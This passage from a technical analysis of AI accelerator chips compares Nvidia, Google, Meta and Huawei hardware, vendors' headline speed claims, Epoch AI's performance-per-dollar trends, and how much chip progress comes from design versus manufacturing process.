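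Gupta and Mugazambi write that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the 8t's matrix units. The chip's 8-bit speed should then be about 6.3 petaflops, or 1.37 times Ironwood's. The pod-level gain of 2.85 is therefore the product of 2 from fewer bits, 1.04 from more chips and 1.37 from faster chips. With both using 8-bit arithmetic, an 8t pod is only about 1.4 times as fast as an Ironwood pod.

Google's other claims may have the same problem. It says the 8t offers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar for large-scale training, which is almost exactly the ratio between the chips' advertised peak speeds, 12.6 and 4.6 petaflops. It also claims up to twice the performance per watt. If that too compares 4-bit with 8-bit arithmetic, efficiency in 8-bit arithmetic may not have improved. Google hasn't published the chips' power or explained either calculation, so this is only a possibility.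 Gupta and Mugazambi list improvements that peak speed doesn't measure, including twice the bandwidth between chips. But memory bandwidth fell from about 7.4 terabytes per second on Ironwood to 6.5 on the 8t.

Meta's 25-fold gain from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500 also mixes 8-bit and 4-bit speeds, though Meta says so. Tom's Hardware gives the speed in each format and the power of each chip.

| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
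|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, petaflops | 1.2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 4-bit speed, petaflops | – | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| Power, watts | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,700 |

Meta's 500 chip is 8.3 times as fast as its 300 in 8-bit arithmetic, and using a smaller number format adds a further factor of three. Power rises 2.1 times, so 8-bit speed per watt improves 3.9 times. Meta doesn't publish the areas of its compute dies, so the gain per unit of silicon area is unknown.

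Most of the improvement comes in the first step, from the MTIA 300 to the 400, which is five times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic for 1.5 times the power. Meta designed the 300 as a low-cost chip for ranking and recommendation models, so it was easy to improve on. XPU.pub's *Meta Bares MTIA Roadmap, Accelerates NPU Development* notes that the 400's peak speeds exceed Blackwell's, which makes the 400 a fairer baseline for later chips. From the 400 to the 500, two generations later, 8-bit speed per watt rises by only about 18%, while memory bandwidth, which Meta considers more important for generating text, triples.

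### Peak speeds and real workloads

A chip reaches its peak speed only if its memory, links and software keep the arithmetic units busy. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, instead measures performance on complete training and inference tasks. Companies run the tests themselves, but they follow common rules, and other entrants can check the results.

In the November 2024 round, Nvidia's B200 was about 2.2 times as fast per GPU as the H100 at fine-tuning the language model Llama 2 70B, and about twice as fast at training GPT-3. The tests used a slightly slower B200 than the one in the specifications table. Its peak 8-bit speed was 2.3 times the H100's, so most of the gain in peak speed carried over to training. Comparing the B200's 4-bit peak with the H100's 8-bit peak would have implied a 4.5-fold gain.

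The B300's extra 4-bit speed also proved useful for inference. In the September 2025 round, the GB300 processed up to about 1.4 times as much text per GPU as the GB200 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, close to its 1.5-times advantage in 4-bit speed. Its larger memory and faster attention may account for part of the gain.

Nvidia claims a much larger gain for Rubin than the increase in its peak speed. ServeTheHome reports that at the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Nvidia compared Rubin racks with GB300 racks on AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark. The test runs the model DeepSeek-v4-PRO on inputs of more than 140,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Nvidia claimed 10 times as many tokens per megawatt for Rubin, and up to 30 times as many in some conditions. But Rubin has only 2.3 times the B300's dense 4-bit speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth, and it probably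 uses more power.

A large part of the difference comes from the choice of operating point. A system can serve many users at once, which produces a lot of text per megawatt but makes each user wait longer, or it can serve fewer users faster. Each system has a maximum speed per user, and its total output falls steeply as it approaches that limit. Comparing two systems at a speed the older one can barely reach therefore gives a very large ratio between their outputs. Nvidia's 30-fold figure comes from the fast end of the range. It may be accurate for a customer who needs very quick replies, but someone processing documents overnight should expect a much smaller gain.

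Nvidia's training estimate is closer to the specifications. The company projects that Rubin could train a very large model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 would need. That implies four times as much work per GPU, compared with a 3.5-fold increase in peak speed for both 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

ServeTheHome also observes that Nvidia now treats the 100-megawatt data centre as its unit. This lets Nvidia count savings in cooling and power management that no chip specification includes. Nvidia says that better power management can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same electricity supply, partly by running them at more efficient settings. But its figure of 1,400 exaflops for the site is 40,000 GPUs multiplied by their full dense 4-bit speed. GPUs running at energy-saving settings may not reach that speed, so the site's real peak could be lower.

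## Whether hardware progress has sped up

Yearly releases might split the same progress into smaller steps, or they might add to it. Suppose a new architecture used to arrive every two years and multiply performance per dollar by 2.25, which is a gain of 50% a year. If a refresh now arrives halfway through and multiplies performance per dollar by 1.5, and the next architecture multiplies it by 1.5 again, buyers end the two years no better off than under the old schedule. But if the refresh multiplies it by 1.33 and the next architecture still multiplies it by 2.25, performance per dollar triples in two years, a gain of 73% a year.

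The gain from a refresh alone doesn't show whether hardware progress has sped up, because the refresh may only have brought forward some of the next architecture's improvement. If so, the next architecture will have less left to gain.

Smaller steps help buyers a little. With a release every two years, the newest chip on sale is on average a year old. Yearly releases cut that to six months, which at 50% annual growth means about 22% more performance. Buyers get this gain only once, and growth then continues at the old rate. With only a few years of data, the one-time gain is easy to mistake for faster growth.

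### What the average dollar buys

The best recent data come from Epoch AI, which calculates a figure for each quarter:

performance per dollar = total performance of the chips sold / total spending on them

The series covers 24 chips from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025 and gives more weight to chips that sell in larger numbers. It measures performance by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which adjusts for the number of bits used in each operation, and spending in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

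The growth was very uneven. The table below, calculated from Epoch AI's data, compares the average purchase with an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.60 | 47% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

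Epoch AI estimates that growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly 100% a year after that. The faster growth came while buyers were moving from Hopper to Blackwell. By the last quarter of 2025 most had moved, and the average rose by only about 2%. The series therefore contains one large step spread over several quarters, and the 49% is the slope of a line fitted to that step and the flat stretch before it.

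### Why earlier estimates are a poor baseline

Epoch AI's earlier estimates were lower. Across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, it found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a gain of about 33% a year. For the GPUs that machine-learning researchers used, it doubled every 2.07 years, or 40% a year. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives its estimate for leading AI chips. The 30% and 49% figures may not be the rates before and after yearly releases began.

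But these studies and the newer series measured different things. The studies counted each chip once, at its release, however many people bought it. The 2006–2021 study mainly used speed in 32-bit arithmetic, so gains from smaller number formats didn't count. For leading data-centre chips, Epoch AI used one-eighth of the price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server, so its figure includes the server hardware, and it adjusted for inflation with a producer price index. The newer series uses the price of the chip alone and adjusts for inflation with consumer prices.

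The estimates are also closer than they look. The 95% interval for the machine-learning GPUs runs from about 25% to 57% a year and overlaps most of the newer interval.

One comparison in the newer work includes years before the yearly schedule. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and is roughly 200 times as fast. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold over nine years, or about 49% a year, the same as the recent trend.

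### The rate from one chip to the next

The next table shows the annualised gains between particular Nvidia chips. It uses Epoch AI's prices and dates each chip by when it shipped in volume, except for the P100, which is dated to mid-2016. The prices are from when each chip was new, except for the A100's, which is from 2022 and 2023.

| Step | Years | Gain in performance per dollar | Yearly growth |
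|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to H100 | 6.5 | About 13 times | 48% |
| A100 to H100 | 2.5 | 1.27 times | 10% |
| H100 to GB200 | 2.0 | 2.15 times | 47% |
| H100 to GB300 | 2.75 | 2.9 times | 47% |

Counting the GB300 refresh doesn't change the rate. It arrived nine months after the GB200 and offered a third more performance per dollar, which is about the gain expected in that time at 47% a year. The rate since the H100 is also about the same as the rate before it, so on these figures, yearly releases have not sped up Nvidia's progress.

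The 10% figure for the A100 step, which is far below 47% and so suggests a speed-up, depends heavily on the choice of price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on reports that A100s sold for $10,000 to $15,000 in 2022 and 2023, when the chip was two or three years old and the H100 was new and scarce. Measured by server prices, performance per dollar grew by about 40% a year before adjusting for inflation. Nvidia's eight-GPU A100 server had a list price of $199,000 in 2020, and SemiAnalysis put an eight-GPU H100 server at about $270,000 in 2023, so the price rose by 36% while TPP rose by a factor of 3.2.

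Prices for the newer chips are uncertain too. Epoch AI puts the price of a GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000 and that of a GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000, so yearly growth since the H100 could be anywhere from 38% to 56% for the GB200 and from 40% to 53% for the GB300. Epoch AI's *Changelog* also records a bug that had made its sales model use inflated Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025. Data like these are too uncertain to show a difference of a few percentage points between two periods.

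### Other explanations for the recent rise

Most of the rise in 2025 would probably have happened without the yearly schedule, because Blackwell came about two years after Hopper, the usual gap between architectures before the schedule began. If buyers of the GB300, the Blackwell refresh, had spent the same money on GB200s, the trend for 2023 to 2025 would have been about 43% a year instead of 49%. The GB300 accounts for at most those six percentage points, because some of its improvement might otherwise have arrived with the next architecture.

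The GB300's gain also came from the 4-bit format. If the chip is scored on its 8-bit speed instead, the trend falls to about 40% a year. Even before yearly releases, ordinary arithmetic speed grew more slowly than the headline figures. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit speed per chip grew by 36% a year, and that tensor cores (matrix multiplication units) and number formats made for machine learning brought further gains.

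Rental prices also indicate what the refresh was worth. According to computedesk's *What does a B300 cost?*, a B200 rented for about $3.82 an hour in April 2026 and a B300 for about $4.03. That 5% premium is very small for a chip with 50% more 4-bit speed and 50% more memory. Either many renters had no use for these improvements, or a few got a bargain. The premium had been close to a dollar an hour in late February, so it may not have settled.

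Changes in Nvidia's profit margin could make hardware progress look faster or slower than it is. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, less than a fifth of what buyers pay for a GB200. Nvidia could have matched the GB300's gain in performance per dollar by cutting the GB200's price by a quarter instead of designing a new chip. The H100's falling price had a smaller effect. Measured from the H100's lower 2025 price, performance per dollar improved by 33% a year from the H100 to the GB200, instead of 47%.

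The prices of Google's and Amazon's chips are a weaker explanation. Trainium2 looks 4.4 times as good per dollar as an H100 because these prices don't include a profit margin like Nvidia's. This raises the average in each quarter but doesn't explain the growth, since Nvidia's A100, H100, H200, GB200 and GB300 alone show a trend of about 51% a year.

The measured rate of progress also depends heavily on which of Google's chips one compares. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for an Ironwood and $4,100 for a Trillium. Ironwood is about 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic for almost three times the price, so it delivers about 15% less performance per dollar. But Trillium was a low-cost chip, and Ironwood's real predecessor for large training runs is the v5p. Ironwood is about five times as fast as the v5p for twice the price, so performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in 23 months,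 or roughly 60% a year.

### Adding Rubin

Rubin is the first new architecture to follow a refresh that increased arithmetic speed, so it tests the two hypotheses better. Its price is less certain than its speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that Nvidia charges large cloud companies $55,000 per Rubin GPU. A full rack costs them about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack.

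Bernstein, another research firm, considers that rack price too low because memory has become more expensive. Its June 2026 estimate is $9.1 million, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Bernstein also uses $55,000 per GPU, but it lists the HBM separately at $1.09 million per rack, assuming that the price of HBM4 rises from $16.6 to about $53 per gigabyte by 2027. With that memory included, each GPU costs about $70,000.

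The table below shows Rubin's gain over the GB300 for each price. The two began shipping in volume 12 months apart, so each gain is also a yearly rate. The figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| Price used for Rubin | Gain per dollar in 4-bit | Gain per dollar in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| GPU at $55,000 | 1.8 times | 2.7 times |
| GPU with HBM at $70,000 | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Rack at $7.8 million | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
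| Rack at $9.1 million | 1.03 times | 1.5 times |

At Bernstein's price for the rack, a customer who already uses 4-bit arithmetic gets almost no extra performance per dollar. But the improvement is large at any of these prices for a customer who uses 8-bit arithmetic, partly because the GB300 did not improve 8-bit speed.

Comparing each new architecture with the next avoids the question of how the refresh between them split the gain. Performance per dollar grew by 47% a year from the H100 to the GB200. From the GB200 to Rubin, it grew by 64% a year if a Rubin GPU costs $55,000, and by 43% if it costs $70,000. Blackwell's delay shortened the second interval to 21 months, which makes that step look faster than it should. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 and costs at least 47% more, so 16-bit performance per dollar hardly improved.

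Three new-architecture steps and two refreshes are very little evidence about whether progress has sped up. One of the refreshes, the H200, can't affect Epoch AI's series, which combines it with the H100 and uses the H100's specifications. The H200 improved on the H100's memory, which TPP doesn't measure.

Peak arithmetic speed may therefore miss part of the progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, measured with this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The useful output per unit of computing power thus rose by almost 80%. The same figure for earlier years would be needed to tell whether this kind of progress has accelerated.

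Nvidia claims even larger gains. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the company's claim that Rubin produces text at about one-tenth of the GB200's cost. Nvidia also claims that the GB300's cost on the AgentX benchmark is as little as one-tenth of the H200's. If both claims applied to the same work, costs would have fallen by much more than peak speeds suggest. But such comparisons depend on how fast each user wants a reply, and they don't show a trend.

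So far, the yearly release schedule seems to have mostly split the same progress into smaller steps. It may have added a few percentage points to the annual rate of progress for buyers who use 4-bit arithmetic. Rubin could still bring a real acceleration if the lower estimate of its GPU price is right and memory prices fall again.

### How quickly buyers adopt a new chip

A new design improves only future chips, so its effect on computing power depends on how quickly production and spending move to it. The move to the GB300 was fast. Buyers spent $9.4 billion on it in the second quarter of 2025, $23.4 billion in the third and $32.0 billion in the fourth, when it accounted for 53% of the spending that Epoch AI tracks. Some of the spending counted in the second quarter probably happened slightly later, because Nvidia's financial quarter ran until late July and Epoch AI's database assumes steady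 sales when converting financial quarters into calendar quarters, according to *AI Chip Sales*.

Buyers still spent $15.5 billion on the GB200 in the last quarter of 2025, more than in the quarter before, so an average over all purchases trails the newest chip. Production of Google's TPUs changes over faster. Epoch AI believes it usually switches from one generation to the next with little overlap, at least within the low-cost chips and within the training chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs than in the previous quarter, and their total computing power doubled, so the average TPU was about 20% more powerful.

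Rapid spending growth gives each yearly release more influence on the installed stock of chips than it would have in a mature market. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the total at the end of that year must have come from chips delivered during it. If sales were level and chips lasted five years, one year's purchases would make up only about a fifth of the chips in use.

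These figures are for delivered chips, which customers still have to install in data centres. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a chip can arrive on schedule and then sit unused until a building or power connection is ready.

Increased spending also accounts for more of the growth in computing power than better chips do. As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that newly sold computing power was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. This implies that spending grew by about 68% a year (2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.68). On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, spending contributed about 56% of the growth and performance per dollar 44%.

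The two rates don't match exactly, because the first counts 8-bit operations since 2024 and the second uses TPP since 2023. If the GB300 is scored on its 8-bit speed, spending's share of the growth rises to about 63%. The share was higher still in 2023, when newly sold computing power was growing about sixfold a year and performance per dollar was nearly flat, so almost all the growth came from buying more chips.

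The yearly schedule makes only a small difference to this total. Without the GB300, the trend in performance per dollar would have been 1.43 times a year, and with the same growth in spending, newly sold computing power would have grown 2.4 times a year instead of 2.5. The timing of new architectures seems to matter more. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but these aren't statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations, since Rubin had brought in no revenue by the end of July.

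### How long older chips stay useful

If buyers had to replace their chips every two or three years, part of each year's spending would only replace retired hardware. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that the largest cloud companies were assuming too long a life for their AI servers. He said the chips had a product cycle of two to three years, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation, the yearly cost of wear and ageing in their accounts, by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Amazon had already cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. An old chip may still work but not be worth the power it uses. NVIDIA claims that a GB300 rack produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as H200 servers. A gain that large would be a strong reason to replace old hardware wherever electricity is short,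 though the figure describes the most favourable conditions.

Nvidia replied that its customers spread the cost over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that A100s from 2020 were still in heavy use. Prices in 2026 support this claim. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* puts refurbished H100 servers at 76% of the price of new ones, and customers have renewed rentals of Hopper chips at higher prices than they first paid. Keeping a chip running is also cheap once the owner has paid for it. Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt site spends about $1.3 billion a year on electricity, while depreciation on a six-year schedule comes to about $7.9 billion a year. But these prices come from a time of shortage. They could fall quickly if supply caught up with demand, and Burry might then be right. Until then, most new accelerators will run alongside the old ones instead of replacing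 them.

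## Improving chips without a new manufacturing process

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has split the growth in peak inference speed of single Nvidia GPUs into factors to estimate how much came from manufacturing and how much from design. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) found a 1,000-fold gain in ten years, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extended the comparison to the B200 and found a gain of about 5,000-fold in twelve years.

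| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Die size | – | 2 |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Gain in speed on Dally's chart | 1,015 | 5,076 |

Multiplied together, the factors closely match the totals. If the split is right, design alone made Nvidia's chips 400 times faster in a decade, and a company could improve its chips a great deal without a new process. But some of these gains can happen only once, and the process factor looks too small.

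### Shorter formats and larger instructions

A chip at its power limit gets faster only if each operation takes less energy. Muralidhar, Borovica-Gajic and Buyya (2022), in *Energy Efficient Computing Systems*, give the power that a circuit uses in switching as

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Activity is how often the wires change between 0 and 1, and capacitance is how much charge they hold at a given voltage. A new process lowers capacitance and sometimes voltage. On a fixed process, designers have to switch fewer circuits or use shorter wires for the same calculation.

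Shorter number formats can greatly improve a chip without a new manufacturing process. To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the bits cuts the work to about a quarter. Dally's figures for an old 45-nanometre process show that multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2. The ratio is about 16, the same as the gain he attributes to shorter formats. But the energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its bits, so going from 32 bits to 8 reduces it just fourfold. Each halving can be used only once, and only two remain between 4 bits and 1.

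Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. A GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs. That overhead is 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed for the arithmetic in a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. Nvidia's tensor cores instead multiply small matrices with one instruction. The 8-bit version uses 160 picojoules for arithmetic with the same 30 picojoules of overhead. Removing the remaining overhead would save only another 16% of the energy, so more complex instructions can add little more efficiency.

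Nvidia probably made its largest gain on nearly the same manufacturing process with the V100 of 2017, the first chip with tensor cores. It was 5.9 times as fast as the P100 of 2016 at the same 300 watts. TSMC made the V100 on a 12-nanometre process, a refinement of the P100's 16-nanometre one, and the die was about a third larger. Programs limited by memory bandwidth gained much less, because bandwidth rose by only 23%.

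### Sparsity, memory and wires

Both of Dally's totals include a doubling of peak speed from sparsity. A model without zeros in the required pattern doesn't get that doubling, so its gains are about 500-fold and 2,500-fold.

Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, called a real energy saving from sparsity "surprisingly difficult", because handling zeros in irregular positions can use more energy than skipping the arithmetic saves. Two research accelerators designed for sparsity, EIE and SCNN, gave only marginal gains at the system level. He still expected progress from skipping zeros in a model's intermediate results, as Rubin now does, and from keeping only 25% or 10% of the values. Sparsity can therefore provide more than one improvement, but only as long as models still work well with the additional zeros.

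Data movement offers more room for improvement. Reading a 32-bit number takes about 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the arithmetic unit, 50 from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip and 640 from external memory. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes only 3.7. Designers therefore cut large matrices into tiles that fit in nearby memory, and reuse each value as often as possible before fetching another. In an Nvidia design study, reusing values across several levels of memory improved energy efficiency by 43%. Designers can repeat such improvements until the chip moves each value almost as few times as possible.

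Memory bandwidth has improved far less than arithmetic speed. The bandwidth of Nvidia's chips rose 32-fold, from 250 gigabytes per second on Kepler, the K20X's architecture, to 8 terabytes per second on the B200. Since each value also shrank from 32 bits to 4, the memory can deliver 256 times as many values per second, but peak arithmetic speed rose 5,000-fold. Faster HBM can provide repeated gains without a new process for the compute die. *Defying Moore*, an article on specialised AI chips, points out that HBM connections exist even on 16-nanometre chips. Memory makers do need new processes of their own, though, so an accelerator on a fixed process still depends on progress in memory manufacturing.

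Engineers can reduce the energy each wire and gate uses by changing a chip's circuits and layout. For example, they can stop the clock in idle units, place blocks that communicate often closer together, or send signals with a smaller change in voltage. Dally estimated that long on-chip wires could use a quarter of the energy. Each of these improvements can usually be made only once to a particular circuit, but a chip has many circuits to improve.

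Engineers can also lower the voltage and clock of the whole chip. Dally describes a tiny Nvidia test chip, made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, that reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt in 4-bit arithmetic. That is about 11 times the B200's dense 4-bit speed per watt. However, half the test chip's inputs were zeros, and it had no HBM to power. It was also running at its lowest voltage, where its clock is 152 megahertz, compared with a maximum of 1,760. At that clock, it does about a third as much arithmetic per unit of area as the B200. Running chips this slowly saves electricity but takes more wafers for the same amount of computing, so it makes sense when electricity is scarce and wafers are not.

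### More silicon and better packaging

The H100's die is already about as large as a lithography machine can print, so Nvidia can't repeat the gain from larger dies, but it can put more dies in each package. The B200 joins two with a link of 10 terabytes per second, fast enough for software to treat them as one GPU, and Nvidia plans to put four in Rubin Ultra. A company can keep adding dies as long as it can cool and assemble the package, but doubling the number of dies also doubles the wafer area each package uses.

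Packaging improves the chip itself when it shortens the distance data travels. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) predicts that packaging will play a central role now that each process node brings a smaller gain. The next step is to stack memory or compute dies on top of one another, as Nvidia plans for Feynman. This could continue for several generations, though, as with memory, only the process for the compute dies stays fixed while TSMC develops new processes for joining them.

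Software can add to all of these gains, even on chips that customers already own. According to Dally, software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on the MLPerf training benchmark in two and a half years. The H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 was in its first results, so a factor of up to 2.5 in that speedup did not come from the new chip.

### What the process factor measures

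Dally credits the move from 28 to 5 nanometres with a factor of 2.5. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), an article on Nvidia's blog, presents this as a break with the era when smaller transistors provided most of the progress. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, over 11 times the K20X's 7.1 billion, and between seven and eight times as many per unit area, so the factor of 2.5 can't measure transistor density.

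In a 2022 talk, Dally expected future process gains of a factor of 2 to 2.5 beyond 16 nanometres. This factor most likely measures energy, since he discussed it under the heading of capacitance. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages, so a chip could hold more of them without using more power. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, has ended, and extra transistors now help a chip at its power limit only to the extent that each one uses less energy. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026) uses the same logic for a move from 6 to 3 nanometres. It multiplies a 1.4-fold saving from lower voltage by a 1.4-fold saving from lower capacitance to get a factor of about two.

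The energy measure is reasonable for a chip at its power limit, but it leaves out manufacturing's contribution to transistor density. At the K20X's density, the H100's transistors would cover more than 6,000 square millimetres, or about eight of the largest possible dies. Nvidia could have invented tensor cores in 2012, but it couldn't have fitted nearly as many of them on a die. Dally's split credits the gains from these extra transistors to the design features that use them.

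Dividing the 1,000-fold gain by the increase in transistors gives a rough correction. Each transistor does about 90 times as much work, instead of the 400 times implied by the three design factors. Some of that 90-fold gain comes from faster clocks, which partly depend on the process. Design still contributed the larger share, but at most 65% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, compared with 87% in Dally's version.

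The table also omits higher power. Dally puts the improvement in energy efficiency over twelve years at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the improvement in speed. The remaining factor of four comes from raising power from 300 watts, his figure for Kepler (Nvidia rated the K20X at 235), to 1,200 for the B200. Using two dies accounts for a factor of two. The other factor of two is higher power per die, which has no row in the table, so the other rows must include its effect.

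How much a new process is worth also depends on the workload. *Defying Moore* models a chip moved from 12 to 3 nanometres with the same die size and memory bandwidth:

speedup = 1 / (m/1 + c/14.5 + w/2.6)

Here m is the share of running time limited by memory, c the share limited by arithmetic, and w the share spent waiting on small operations. Arithmetic gets 14.5 times faster because the chip holds 6.7 times as many units and each runs 2.2 times as fast. The 2.6 is one of several values the article uses for small operations. For a language model with m = 0.26, c = 0.64 and w = 0.10, the speedup is only 2.9. The speedup from 7 to 3 nanometres is 1.45. The model is fairly accurate for past chips. It predicted that the A100 would run the language model BERT 2.3 times as fast as the V100, and the measured speedup was 2.1.

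*Defying Moore* also describes a 12-nanometre design called Galileo that would beat the A100 and H100. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), which proposes automating chip architecture, concludes that architecture now matters more than process. It adds that a 12-nanometre tape-out cycle takes three to four months, compared with six to nine at 3 nanometres. Galileo exists only in simulation, so while it is a reason to look for unused potential in old processes, proving that potential exists would take a real chip that delivers the same performance with finished software.

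### The Accelerator Wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, developed a more careful way to separate design from manufacturing. From the datasheets of 1,612 processors and 1,001 GPUs, they built a model that predicts how fast a chip should be, given its process, its die size or transistor count, its clock and its power limit. They then calculated

chip specialisation return = actual gain / gain predicted from the physical chip

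If a chip is four times as fast as its predecessor, and its physical resources alone predict a fourfold speedup, its return is 1, meaning that its designers added nothing. Unlike Dally's process factor, this prediction includes extra transistors. It also accounts for the power limit. In the model, a large 5-nanometre die limited to 800 watts loses about 70% of its potential speed.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff found very little progress from design in mature applications. In five tests using three popular games, frame rates rose four- to sixfold between 2011 and 2017, while the return from design ended between 0.95 and 1.44. That return hardly changed over the longer period from Nvidia's 65-nanometre Tesla architecture to its 16-nanometre Pascal. For chips built to mine Bitcoin, speed per area rose 510-fold, with better transistors contributing a factor of 307 and design a factor of 1.7. Design had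 made a much bigger difference earlier, through miners' one-time switch from general-purpose processors to dedicated chips.

For image-recognition neural networks, by contrast, the return on FPGAs, chips that users can rewire after manufacture, improved by up to six times within a few years. The researchers expected even this improvement to level off. In a post for SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, they argued that "optimization gains are non-recurring" and that there are only so many ways to map a calculation onto a fixed number of transistors.

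Their forecast assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last process, but manufacturing has since moved on to 3 and 2 nanometres. The forecast allowed for GPUs running games 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast, and FPGAs running neural networks 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast with 2.7 to 3.5 times the energy efficiency. It didn't cover data-centre GPUs, so later AI chips can't strictly confirm or refute it, but the V100 and H100 give a rough comparison. In 16-bit arithmetic, the 5-nanometre-class H100 does 3.4 times as much per watt as the V100, about what the forecast allowed for neural networks. The B200 does 5 times as much per watt as the V100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and 20 times as much when it uses 4-bit arithmetic.

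Speed per transistor, a simpler version of their test, works for the chips released since 2020. The figures below are in dense teraflops per billion transistors, calculated from Nvidia's specifications.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5.8 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| 8-bit floating point | – | 24.7 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 52.1 |
| 4-bit | – | – | 48.1 | 72.1 | 104.2 |

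Nvidia's 16-bit performance per transistor has not improved since the H100, despite two new architectures and a new process. This closely resembles the wall that Fuchs and Wentzlaff described. Nvidia got around it by reducing the precision of the calculations, first to 8 bits and then to 4, and by giving the shorter formats more of the chip. A neural network can often give nearly the same answer with less precise numbers, while a game has to draw the same picture on every GPU. The forecast for games was a poor guide to AI chips because of this difference, but Nvidia can only keep using it until precision can't be reduced any further.

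### Nvidia's gains on one process

Nvidia made both the K20X (2012) and the Maxwell-based M40 (2015) on a 28-nanometre process. On Dally's chart, the M40 is 1.74 times as fast as the K20X, a gain of about 20% a year. All of this gain comes from 14% more active cores and a 52% faster clock. Maxwell's designers had reorganised the cores so that each operation took less energy, which allowed the clock to run faster with only slightly more power.

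Some of the improvement came from other changes. The K20X had one of its 15 blocks of cores switched off, while the M40 used every block on its die. Nvidia also removed most of the hardware for 64-bit arithmetic, which is needed for scientific work but not for games or neural networks. This fits a pattern in Fuchs and Wentzlaff's results, where the first architecture on a new process tends to use it poorly and later ones use it better. A company that stays on one process can get this gain for only a generation or two.

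Design seems to have contributed less to the step from Hopper to Blackwell. Dally accounts for the fivefold gain from the H100 to the B200 with three changes between his two lists. He doubles the factor for number formats, adds a factor of two for the second die, and multiplies the process factor by 1.2, even though both chips use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre class. The factors for instructions and sparsity stay the same. By Nvidia's own accounting, the only design gain in peak speed came from the 4-bit format.

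The B300's designers increased its 4-bit speed mainly by reducing its speed in other formats, much as Maxwell's designers had reduced 64-bit speed. Each such trade makes the chip better for AI and worse for something else, and leaves less speed in other formats to trade away next time.

### Huawei's yearly roadmap

Huawei has to rely on these methods more than Nvidia does, because US export controls cut it off from TSMC's advanced processes. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes the compute dies for Huawei's Ascend 910C on a 7-nanometre-class process. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that China would lag behind in process nodes "for a relatively long time", but he promised a new generation of chips every year with twice the computing power of the last.

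Huawei updated the plan in September 2026. The table combines specifications from Xu, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026) and TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 960* (2026).

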